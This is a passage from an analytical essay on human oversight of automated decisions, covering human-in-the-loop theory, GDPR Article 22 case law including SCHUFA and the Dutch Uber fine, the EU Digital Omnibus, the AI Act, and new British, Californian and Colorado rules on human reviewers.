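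In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues for a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever machines outperform people. Lobel thinks lawmakers apply a double standard, listing the machine's risks without asking how the human compares. The comparison should cover performance, scale and access, opacity, how easily someone can trace a failure, the prospects for improvement, and liability. If the machine is safer, a rule that keeps a human in charge leads to avoidable deaths, and it does the most harm where the stakes are highest.

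Lobel's main examples come from transport and don't involve decisions about people's entitlements. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring human safety operators in self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, in 2023 and 2024. Lobel agrees with the vetoes and cites an official estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes. The estimate doesn't measure how many crashes a machine would cause, so it can't provide the comparison Lobel asks for. Lobel also cites the aviation rule that lets aircraft fly only a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. The pilots remain in the cockpit, so the rule still keeps a human on the loop.

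Many people who qualify to have a criminal record cleared never manage to apply, and Lobel endorses Colleen Chien's proposal that the state find and clear these records automatically. This would spare people the burden of applying, and hardly anyone would insist on a hearing before a decision in their favor. An agency that can check incomes by computer could similarly offer rent help to people who qualify but have never applied. The arguments for a human decider mostly concern refusals and punishments, so they needn't rule out automatic decisions like these.

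### People who only seem to decide

Suppose the agency responds to complaints by having a clerk read out the refusals at a counter, with no power to change them. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) analyse such arrangements by separating whether a person is involved from whether a person appears to be. They count someone as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence over the particular case. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's definition, under which a clerk who rubber-stamps decisions is still in the loop.

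| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | Manifest humanity: an ordinary trial | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk who can only recite the rules |
| **No person seems to be involved** | Faux automation: "automatic" content moderation done largely by hidden workers | Full automation: a lottery |

"Skeuomorphic" comes from design, where it describes a feature kept for familiarity after it has lost its function, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require paper. The driver has no real chance to contest the decision but, seeing a human face, assumes that a good argument or a sad story might work and wastes effort on trying. The woman at the counter would be in the same position.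 She might have been better off with the letter, because she would have had less reason to think that pleading could help.

Faux automation misleads people in the other direction. Users of Expensify, an app that processes expense claims, thought software was reading their receipts and were dismayed to learn that hired workers read some of them. People who think only a machine will see their information may reveal things they would hide from a stranger. They also blame the technology for human mistakes and demand the wrong remedy. The pretence hides the workers too, some of whom earn about two dollars an hour.

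The two illusions can occur together. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that made restaurant and salon bookings by phone in a voice realistic enough to pass for a person's. Google later admitted that humans started about a quarter of the calls and stepped into about 15 percent of those the software began.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that some human façades might be justified, such as a person delivering grave medical news when a machine made the prognosis, or a care robot with a human manner comforting a patient. They find it much harder to think of a good use for faux automation. Their closest example is the firing squad, in which one rifle traditionally holds a blank so that nobody knows who fired the fatal shot. Their larger worry is about democracy, because voters can't decide whether they want a service automated if they don't know whether it already is.

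### Room to question

Some writers focus less on who decides than on what the affected person can do about it. The political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat proposes a qualified right to freedom from automation in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (2023). This right would protect people's ability to work, to know the source of what they read and watch, and to make their own decisions. Bhorat presents it as a claim that society recognises as legitimate, whether or not a state enforces it, and doesn't want to dismantle existing technology. One case is the South African supermarket chain Pick n Pay, which tried out self-service tills in 2016 and dropped them after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott.

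In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat asks that people "sit at the apex of decisions that materially affect them" and have ways to challenge automated decisions, such as an ombudsman for algorithms. It isn't clear which people should be at the apex. Bhorat argues that citizens who stop making decisions lose the ability to make them well. That is a good reason to keep officials and voters in practice, but a benefits claimant doesn't decide her own claim, whether an official or a machine does, so a way to challenge the decision would help her more.

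Most research on human oversight asks whether the judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgement when using AI. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that it should also ask whether the person affected "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" the decision. The woman has no such room, because she can't question a reason she never received. She would have been no better off if an official had decided her case personally and sent the same letter with no reason in it.

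Ji is also dissatisfied with the popular remedy of telling people what they would have to change to get a different result. The agency could tell the woman that she would qualify if she earned forty pounds a week less. That would be accurate, but it takes the limit for granted, and she may think the limit is the problem. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a whole life, such as a career, so applying the argument to a rent claim stretches it a little. It still suggests that some of the woman's questions are for a legislature, and that neither a program nor a caseworker can answer them.

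### Which disagreements are about facts?

If the agency added its one sentence of explanation and a phone number for someone with the power to reopen the file, most of these writers would have few objections left, even though the decision would still be automated. Huq might object to the cost of the phone line. Someone who believes the agency owed the woman a hearing before it refused her would still think it had wronged her.

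Some of the remaining disputes are factual, and research could narrow them by testing whether human reviewers remove more errors than they add, whether the people who appeal are the ones with good cases, and whether claimants feel more respected by an official or by a program. Lobel's case for a duty to automate depends almost entirely on such findings in each area, and so does much of Huq's case against individual review.

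Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on all the facts. People could still disagree about whether someone is owed a hearing that can't change the result, whether equality requires a judge who could also be put on trial, and how far a system's better average results make up for what it does to one person. Agreement on the facts also wouldn't settle Cox's uncertainty about what counts as "better".

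The two kinds are easy to confuse. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and treats this as an irrational bias that the law should help to correct. That view is fair if the patients misjudged how good the machine was. But some may have understood the odds and still preferred a person, and more evidence about accuracy would not show that they were mistaken.

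## When do European courts and regulators say a human has decided?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a bank's refusal of a loan if the refusal counts as a decision, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects for the applicant or affects her in a similarly significant way. If all three conditions are met, the bank needs one of the article's exceptions and must have the right safeguards in place. If any is not met, the refusal falls outside Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duty to keep data accurate.

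Many of the important disputes have been about the words "decision" and "solely", because a bank can easily put an employee in front of the screen but can't do much about how badly a refusal affects people.

### A ban or a right to object

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" these decisions, and for years lawyers disagreed about what that meant. On one reading, it works like the right to object to direct marketing, so a bank may automate its refusals until an applicant complains. The article's wording and its place in a chapter on the rights of the data subject suggest this reading. On the other reading, it is a ban, and a bank breaks it as soon as its computer refuses someone, unless an exception applies.

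The exceptions make more sense on the second reading. One of them covers people who have given explicit consent, and requiring consent would be odd if the bank could go ahead without it until somebody objected. An applicant who has consented can still ask for a person to intervene, so the exception would hardly matter if an applicant who never consented could get no more than that.

National data protection authorities treated Article 22 as a ban in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It called the article a prohibition in principle and held that the people affected do not have to invoke it individually.

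This matters most for people who don't know they have the right. The trade publication PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Under the first reading, companies could have kept automating decisions about those people indefinitely.

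### The score as the decision

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies it to lenders. One lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving an unfavourable assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

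The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Under a narrower reading, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The Court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score automatically and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

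A clerk who sees a low score and refuses a loan is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the clerk's signature no longer proves that the law will treat a human as the decider. If the bank draws strongly on scores from an outside agency, the agency may already have made the decision that matters under Article 22.

This comes close to the European Parliament's failed attempt to cover decisions that rested "predominantly" on automated processing, at least where one company calculates the score and another acts on it. Reliance on the score is still hard to measure. A judge can count how often low scores end in refusals, but a high rate doesn't prove that clerks are deferring to the score, because a careful clerk will usually agree with a score that predicts repayment well. SCHUFA responded to the judgment by reporting that most of its customers regarded the score as important but not usually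 decisive on its own. Both SCHUFA and its customers now have a legal reason to take that view.

The judgment's implications are less clear for a bank that calculates its own scores. The Court was worried about a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another makes the final decision, and there is no such gap when one bank does both. The outcome of a dispute would then probably depend on whether the bank's clerk played a real part in the decision.

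Credit agencies can still score people after the judgment by relying on an exception, such as a national law that authorises the scoring and protects the people scored. The Court of Justice left the referring court to decide whether Germany's provision on scoring qualified, which that court seriously doubted. PPC Land lists several later rulings in the same area. The Austrian data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

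### A symbolic act in Kraków

Under the 2018 guidelines, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies whatever the system produces, so a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who rubber-stamps refusals therefore doesn't count, which puts the regulators closer to Brennan-Marquez and colleagues than to Baum and Laux.

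The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach on 4 April 2023, in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that specialist staff at its Kraków office had reviewed the evidence before closing the accounts, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court considered the human contribution not much more than a purely symbolic act, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or level of knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had no chance to speak to them.

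Some of this reasoning is about proof. Uber, unlike the drivers, knew what its staff in Kraków did, so the court held the gaps in the evidence against the company. That seems fair, but a company might do better next time by keeping fuller records. Training certificates, case notes and a recorded interview with each driver would help to show that people took part, but not that those people ever noticed a mistake.

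The other cases concerned ordinary working conditions. The court reasoned that automated systems that allocate rides and set fares can significantly affect drivers because they influence their earnings, and it required the companies to explain these systems. Ola also had to disclose information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. Both companies had relied on trade secrecy, but the court wasn't persuaded that this justified withholding everything.

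The Dutch authority has since drafted guidance on what makes human intervention "meaningful". According to PPC Land, the draft it published for consultation in March 2025 required reviewers to have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. The second requirement is more demanding, because a bank can give a clerk that power by editing a job description but would have to look at the clerk's decisions to find out whether the clerk ever uses it.

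### Effects and exceptions

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, as when an agency stops a benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The factors in the 2018 guidelines are how far the decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is lasting, and whether it excludes the person from something. An algorithm that decides whether someone can work today probably meets this threshold, while one that chooses which shoe advertisement to show them normally doesn't.

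A company needs an exception for any decision that meets all three conditions. The first exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person affected. The guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so convenience is not enough if an equally effective but less intrusive method exists. In their example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may have no practical way to find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications. A small lender with thirty applications a week would struggle to make the same argument.

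The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, if the law also contains suitable safeguards. The third is explicit consent. Consent must be free, and a borrower who would otherwise go without the loan may have little freedom to refuse. To use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, the company must also have either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and it must have measures in place to protect the person.

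The safeguards required under the contract and consent exceptions, which include human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, can come after the machine has decided. A company covered by an exception can therefore lawfully use software with a reviewer whom people can phone afterwards, while a company using the same software without an exception needs a reviewer before every decision.

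### What the applicant must be told

It is hard to contest a decision without knowing how the company reached it. The GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but lawyers had long argued over how much companies had to disclose. The Court of Justice ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

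A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had found CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK asked the agency for an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give one. A federal court later found that the agency still hadn't explained enough. The Vienna city authority, which had to enforce that finding, refused to act, saying the agency had already done enough. The case reached the Court of Justice after years of litigation.

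The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to CK's data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither would help an ordinary reader. The Court thought it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

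The Court ruled that an agency that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law cannot let agencies withhold trade secrets in every case. This procedure would have addressed SCHUFA's refusal to disclose its weights to OQ, but it would have added another stage to the process.

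The ruling requires an explanation of what happened in the particular case, so a general leaflet about credit scoring is not enough. This standard is demanding, and if Cox is right about judicial reasoning, many honest judges could not meet it for their own decisions. The suggestion about different data is easier to satisfy, and it would help an applicant who could correct or change something. However, Ji criticises this kind of explanation for taking the system's rules for granted.

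PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, and that the Dutch authority opened a consultation on explanations in April 2026. Both developments make the right to contest an automated decision more useful to applicants who already know they have it, but neither requires a human to make the decision.

### The Uber fine

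In 2020, before the Amsterdam appeal rulings, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint about automated decisions with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers in France. It added to the complaint in 2021. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber.

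The fine concerned two kinds of deactivation between 2018 and 2022. When Uber's systems flagged a driver for possible fraud, they temporarily deactivated the driver's account. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, describes two of the patterns the systems checked for: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers with low customer ratings could also lose access temporarily, and those whose ratings stayed low could lose it permanently.

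The authority found that both kinds of decision were solely automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention" in making them, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) puts it. It also found the effects significant, since a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a second infringement, under Article 13 of the GDPR, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority says Uber has since stopped both infringements.

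Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have reviewed these decisions before they took effect. If one of the exceptions had applied, Article 22 would have let Uber suspend a driver first and bring in a person when the driver asked for one. One can argue for suspending first in cases of suspected fraud, because passengers may keep losing money while a file waits for a reviewer. The argument is much weaker for low ratings, which build up over many trips and give a company plenty of time to have someone review them.

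Uber, which disputes the decision, told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. This could support an argument that the temporary suspensions were not significant, because duration is a factor in the guidelines, but it is not a denial that software imposed them. The argument may depend on how long the suspensions lasted, since even a few days without fares could be serious for drivers who live from week to week.

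The authority and Uber disagree about what happened to drivers with low ratings. The authority found that computers sometimes deactivated these drivers permanently, while Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports that Uber "no longer" does this through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. But DutchNews was drawing on Uber's statement to Reuters, so the difference may just be loose paraphrasing.

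Uber also calls the fine disproportionate. It says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 and, as IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports, that it ended the practices years ago. That figure covers one year of the period and leaves out drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it understates how many people the case concerns. But Uber has a point that the amount doesn't reflect how many drivers were harmed. Regulators may fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land calculates that this fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. A smaller company that treated the same number of drivers the same way would face a much lower maximum.

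The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The same group of French drivers had already prompted Dutch fines on Uber of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU. Uber is contesting those fines and has appealed the new one, on which no court had made a final decision as of October 2026. Reuters notes that companies often get such fines reduced or reversed after years of appeals. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

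The appeal might not clarify, as IO+ expects, the boundary between software that flags a case for a person to decide and software whose recommendation a person merely approves. Because the authority found no human involvement at all, judges could uphold the fine without saying how much would have been enough. The quality of Uber's review would matter only if the company first persuaded them that people had reviewed the permanent deactivations. For now, the 2023 appeal ruling over the Kraków office is a better guide to how much human involvement is enough.

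### Rewriting Article 22

The rule behind the fine may change before the appeals end. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it presented as simplification. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions in Article 22 with a provision that a company may make such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

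Those are the exceptions that already exist. A rule that allows something only under three conditions permits the same conduct as a rule that bans it except under those conditions, so the change of form makes no logical difference. The new wording would even confirm that the limits apply without anyone having to object first. The change could still matter in court, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and a company could argue that conditions for a permission deserve a more generous reading.

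The Commission also proposed letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the guidelines' strict test much weaker. The small lender with thirty applications a week, for example, would no longer fail that test merely because its clerk had time to read them.

*The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) presents objections from Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi). Domínguez de Olazábal argues that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation can become lawful simply because the business model depends on it. The objection is strong because a company could create the necessity by dismissing its reviewers. But the strict test can be hard to apply. A human could make almost any decision about a contract,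 slowly and at some cost, and the present wording gives companies little guidance on how much delay or expense makes automation necessary.

PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the Commission's text. That is probably right about the contract exception, because Uber could have argued that policing fraud and poor service was necessary for its contracts with drivers and that it did not matter whether human staff were available. Uber would still have had to offer safeguards, and the separate finding that it had not informed drivers properly would still have stood.

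Both the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must agree to the proposal. The Council's first draft, from February 2026, would remove the Commission's proposed permission for fully automated decisions and keep the existing ban, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22.

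By May the position was more mixed. The preamble in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, again described Article 22 as giving people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. But the same paragraph kept the Commission's looser idea of necessity, under which the fact that a human could decide does not stop a company from using a machine. It also kept the Commission's point that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one. A preamble guides interpretation but isn't itself the rule. Still, if the governments kept this combination, they would restore the language of a right while making one of its exceptions easier to use, and the exception could well matter more to the applicant at the bank.

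The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' summary, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, covers the definition of personal data, scientific research, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, but doesn't mention automated decisions. The GDPR section of the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't either. These omissions are only weak evidence of what the governments agreed. They could have left Article 22 nearly as it was, or a change to the meaning of "necessary" could have been too technical for a summary. The May draft shows what the governments were considering five months earlier, but they may have finally agreed something different.

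Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed. The joint draft doesn't bind Parliament, which had not yet agreed its position when the Council announced its mandate in October. The two can start negotiating only once Parliament has agreed a position, and the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains in force until they adopt new wording.

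## What do newer laws require of the human reviewer?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention but doesn't specify what authority and competence the reviewer needs, so regulators and judges had to work that out. Some newer laws include such requirements and make the organisation responsible for meeting them. An employer must then have a capable reviewer in place even if no worker asks for one, which helps people who don't know their rights.

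Warehouse dismissals are a good test of these laws. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports, says that about 300 full-time workers, out of about 2,500, lost their jobs for inefficiency at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year.

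Suppose similar software gives a worker a low productivity score because her scanner kept failing and the system logged the lost minutes as idle time. The software recommends dismissal, and her manager, who has forty such recommendations to get through, clicks "approve".

### The AI Act's overseer

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either AI used in sensitive areas, including credit scoring, hiring, dismissal and monitoring workers' performance, or AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

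Article 14 applies mainly to the firm that builds the system. The firm must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. One is to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it is malfunctioning. The manager would need to know, for instance, that the software can't tell a broken scanner from an idle worker.

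Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Statutes rarely name a psychological tendency, but this duty is weak, since a warning on the manager's screen might satisfy it. The requirement that overseers be able to interpret the output is more concrete. If the screen shows a score of 31, the manager must be able to find out whether that is a percentage of the target or a ranking against colleagues.

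The last two abilities concern control. An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A stop button makes more sense for a robot arm than for a system that produces scores, but in the warehouse it could mean suspending all recommendations until someone has repaired the scanners.

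None of this requires a person to approve each decision, so the overseer's role is corrective in Baum and Laux's sense. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the employer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also follow the builder's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. A separate article lets a person adversely affected by a significant decision ask for an explanation of the system's role, but the Act doesn't entitle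 her to have someone reconsider the decision.

The employer would break Article 26 if it left the approvals to a manager who lacked training or the power to refuse. If the manager had both but didn't look, the breach is harder to identify, because the article mostly requires the employer to make oversight possible. The employer might still have broken it by ignoring instructions that called for proper checks. The Act has no special rule that makes the employer prove it complied, so a regulator would have to establish the breach, with the help of the employer's logs. Fines for deployers can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

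These duties don't apply yet. An amendment published in July 2026 moved the start for the first class of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Difficulties with technical standards contributed to the delay, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm also notes that a system already on the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private warehouse that installs scoring software in early 2027 might never have to meet Article 14 or 26. Its workers could still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. The Amsterdam appeal court applied that article when it held gaps in Uber's evidence about its reviewers against the company.

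### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation.

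These provisions, in force since February 2026, also relax the old restriction. A company may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them give their views and contest the result, and has a person intervene when they ask. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

In the warehouse case, a tribunal or regulator would probably find the manager's click meaningless. The dismissal would then be solely automated, which is lawful as long as the employer offered the safeguards. If the click counted as meaningful, the employer would owe the worker none of those safeguards. An employer therefore still gains by describing its managers as decision-makers, an incentive that Wilson and colleagues criticise in European law. But British data protection law requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so the employer would need some record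 of what the manager did. The worker might do better under ordinary employment law, where an employer facing an unfair dismissal claim has to show its reason for the dismissal.

### Corroboration in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. If the decision goes ahead, the employee gets a written notice of the system's role, with contact details for a person who can tell her more, and may ask for a description of her own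 data.

Clicking does not corroborate the score, so the warehouse has probably broken this law. But a slightly more diligent manager could comply without discovering the mistake. The law lets the reviewer use the data behind the score "or" other information, such as personnel files, peer reviews and interviews. If the manager opened the scanner log, the idle minutes in it would appear to confirm the score, because the faulty scanner produced both. Asking the worker would have revealed the fault, but the law does not require interviews.

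The rule on proof is more favourable to her. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. But the drafting is careless. The burden shifts after proof of a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision, while the rest of the statute refers to discipline and termination. An employer could argue that a dismissal doesn't shift the burden, but would probably fail, because the same sentence later requires proof about "the disciplinary or termination decision".

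The word "deactivation" is left over from earlier drafts of the bill, which covered "workers" and the closing of their accounts. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators narrowed the bill to employees, removed workers' right to sue, and replaced a copy of the last twelve months of a worker's data with a description of it. Drivers like those in the Dutch case against Uber would probably get nothing from the final version if they worked as contractors.

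Only California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. If the law had applied in Baltimore and each of those 300 dismissals had violated it once, the civil penalties would have totaled $150,000.

From 1 January 2027, larger businesses in California must also follow the state's new privacy regulations when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Thompson Coburn's *California's ADMT Rules Under the CCPA* explains that a person counts as involved only if they know how to use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A manager who only clicks to approve the output would fail this test, which is close to the one in the European guidelines of 2018.

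### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law aimed at algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that a senator introduced the replacement bill on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services. Its description of the reviewer is the most detailed in any of these statutes. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence. They also need enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it, and they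 must not "default to the system output". Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that an overseer be able to disagree, whereas Colorado's definition excludes a reviewer who has that ability and doesn't use it.

But this reviewer examines the decision only after it is made, if the person affected asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, narrow that exception. A company that refuses a review as too costly must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The relevant factors include the harm to the person and whether qualified staff are available.

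Under the adopted rules, quoted by Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, a system's output is also "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores or classifies a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. In one of the official examples, the presumption applies even though the hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate as well as seeing their AI scores. The employer can rebut it with evidence that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence of a decision that went against the software's output also helps.

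Having a person sign off therefore helps a company less in Colorado than under Article 22. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that Colorado has no general exemption for decisions that a human reviews. A well-documented independent review may still take a decision outside the law, but a nominal one does not.

The warehouse would be unlikely to rebut the presumption, because its manager looked only at the recommendation. The law would then apply to the dismissal, though it wouldn't make it illegal. The employer should have given notice that it used the system, and must explain the system's role within 30 days of the decision. If the worker asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, without help from AI, so she could be out of work for more than a month before a reviewer learns about the scanner.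 She can also ask the company to correct false data, which might include the idle minutes, but the statute doesn't require the company to correct a score.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post. With so few staff, the office will depend heavily on companies choosing to comply.

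### Employers and unions

Business groups object most strongly to the presumption of influence. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that it confuses correlation with causation. The October draft presumed influence when a reviewer had seen an output and the decision matched it. It would therefore presume that an accurate tool had influenced a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion. The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't mention a match, so the presumption seems to have become broader.

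The Chamber is right that a manager who agrees with the machine hasn't necessarily deferred to it, and the same difficulty arises in the European case about SCHUFA's credit scores. But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and only the employer knows what else its manager read. It seems reasonable to presume deference unless the employer's records show otherwise, provided that keeping those records costs less than the mistakes they prevent.

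Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and that statement isn't binding. The rules also slow recruiters down. Staney observes that companies bought these tools so that recruiters could get through candidates faster, but Colorado now treats the time a recruiter spends as part of the evidence. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, added that Colorado's threshold is far lower than the one in California's privacy regulations, so a company operating in both states faces two different tests.

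California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even innocuous tools. SB 947 dropped the advance notice as a concession to employers, so a worker learns about the system only after it has contributed to her punishment. Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer quoted by SmarterArticles, still thinks the package imposes too many requirements for each tool.

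The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947. When asked about the bill's purpose, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said, "That bosses should have souls." Her argument is about dignity, so it would apply even if an algorithm's score were accurate. Annette Bernhardt, a labour researcher at Berkeley, reported that workers found it dehumanising to have an algorithm watch and control them, and that they also feared losing their jobs to automation. A human reviewer can help with the first complaint, but the bill does nothing about job losses, since an employer could still replace a whole shift of workers with robots.

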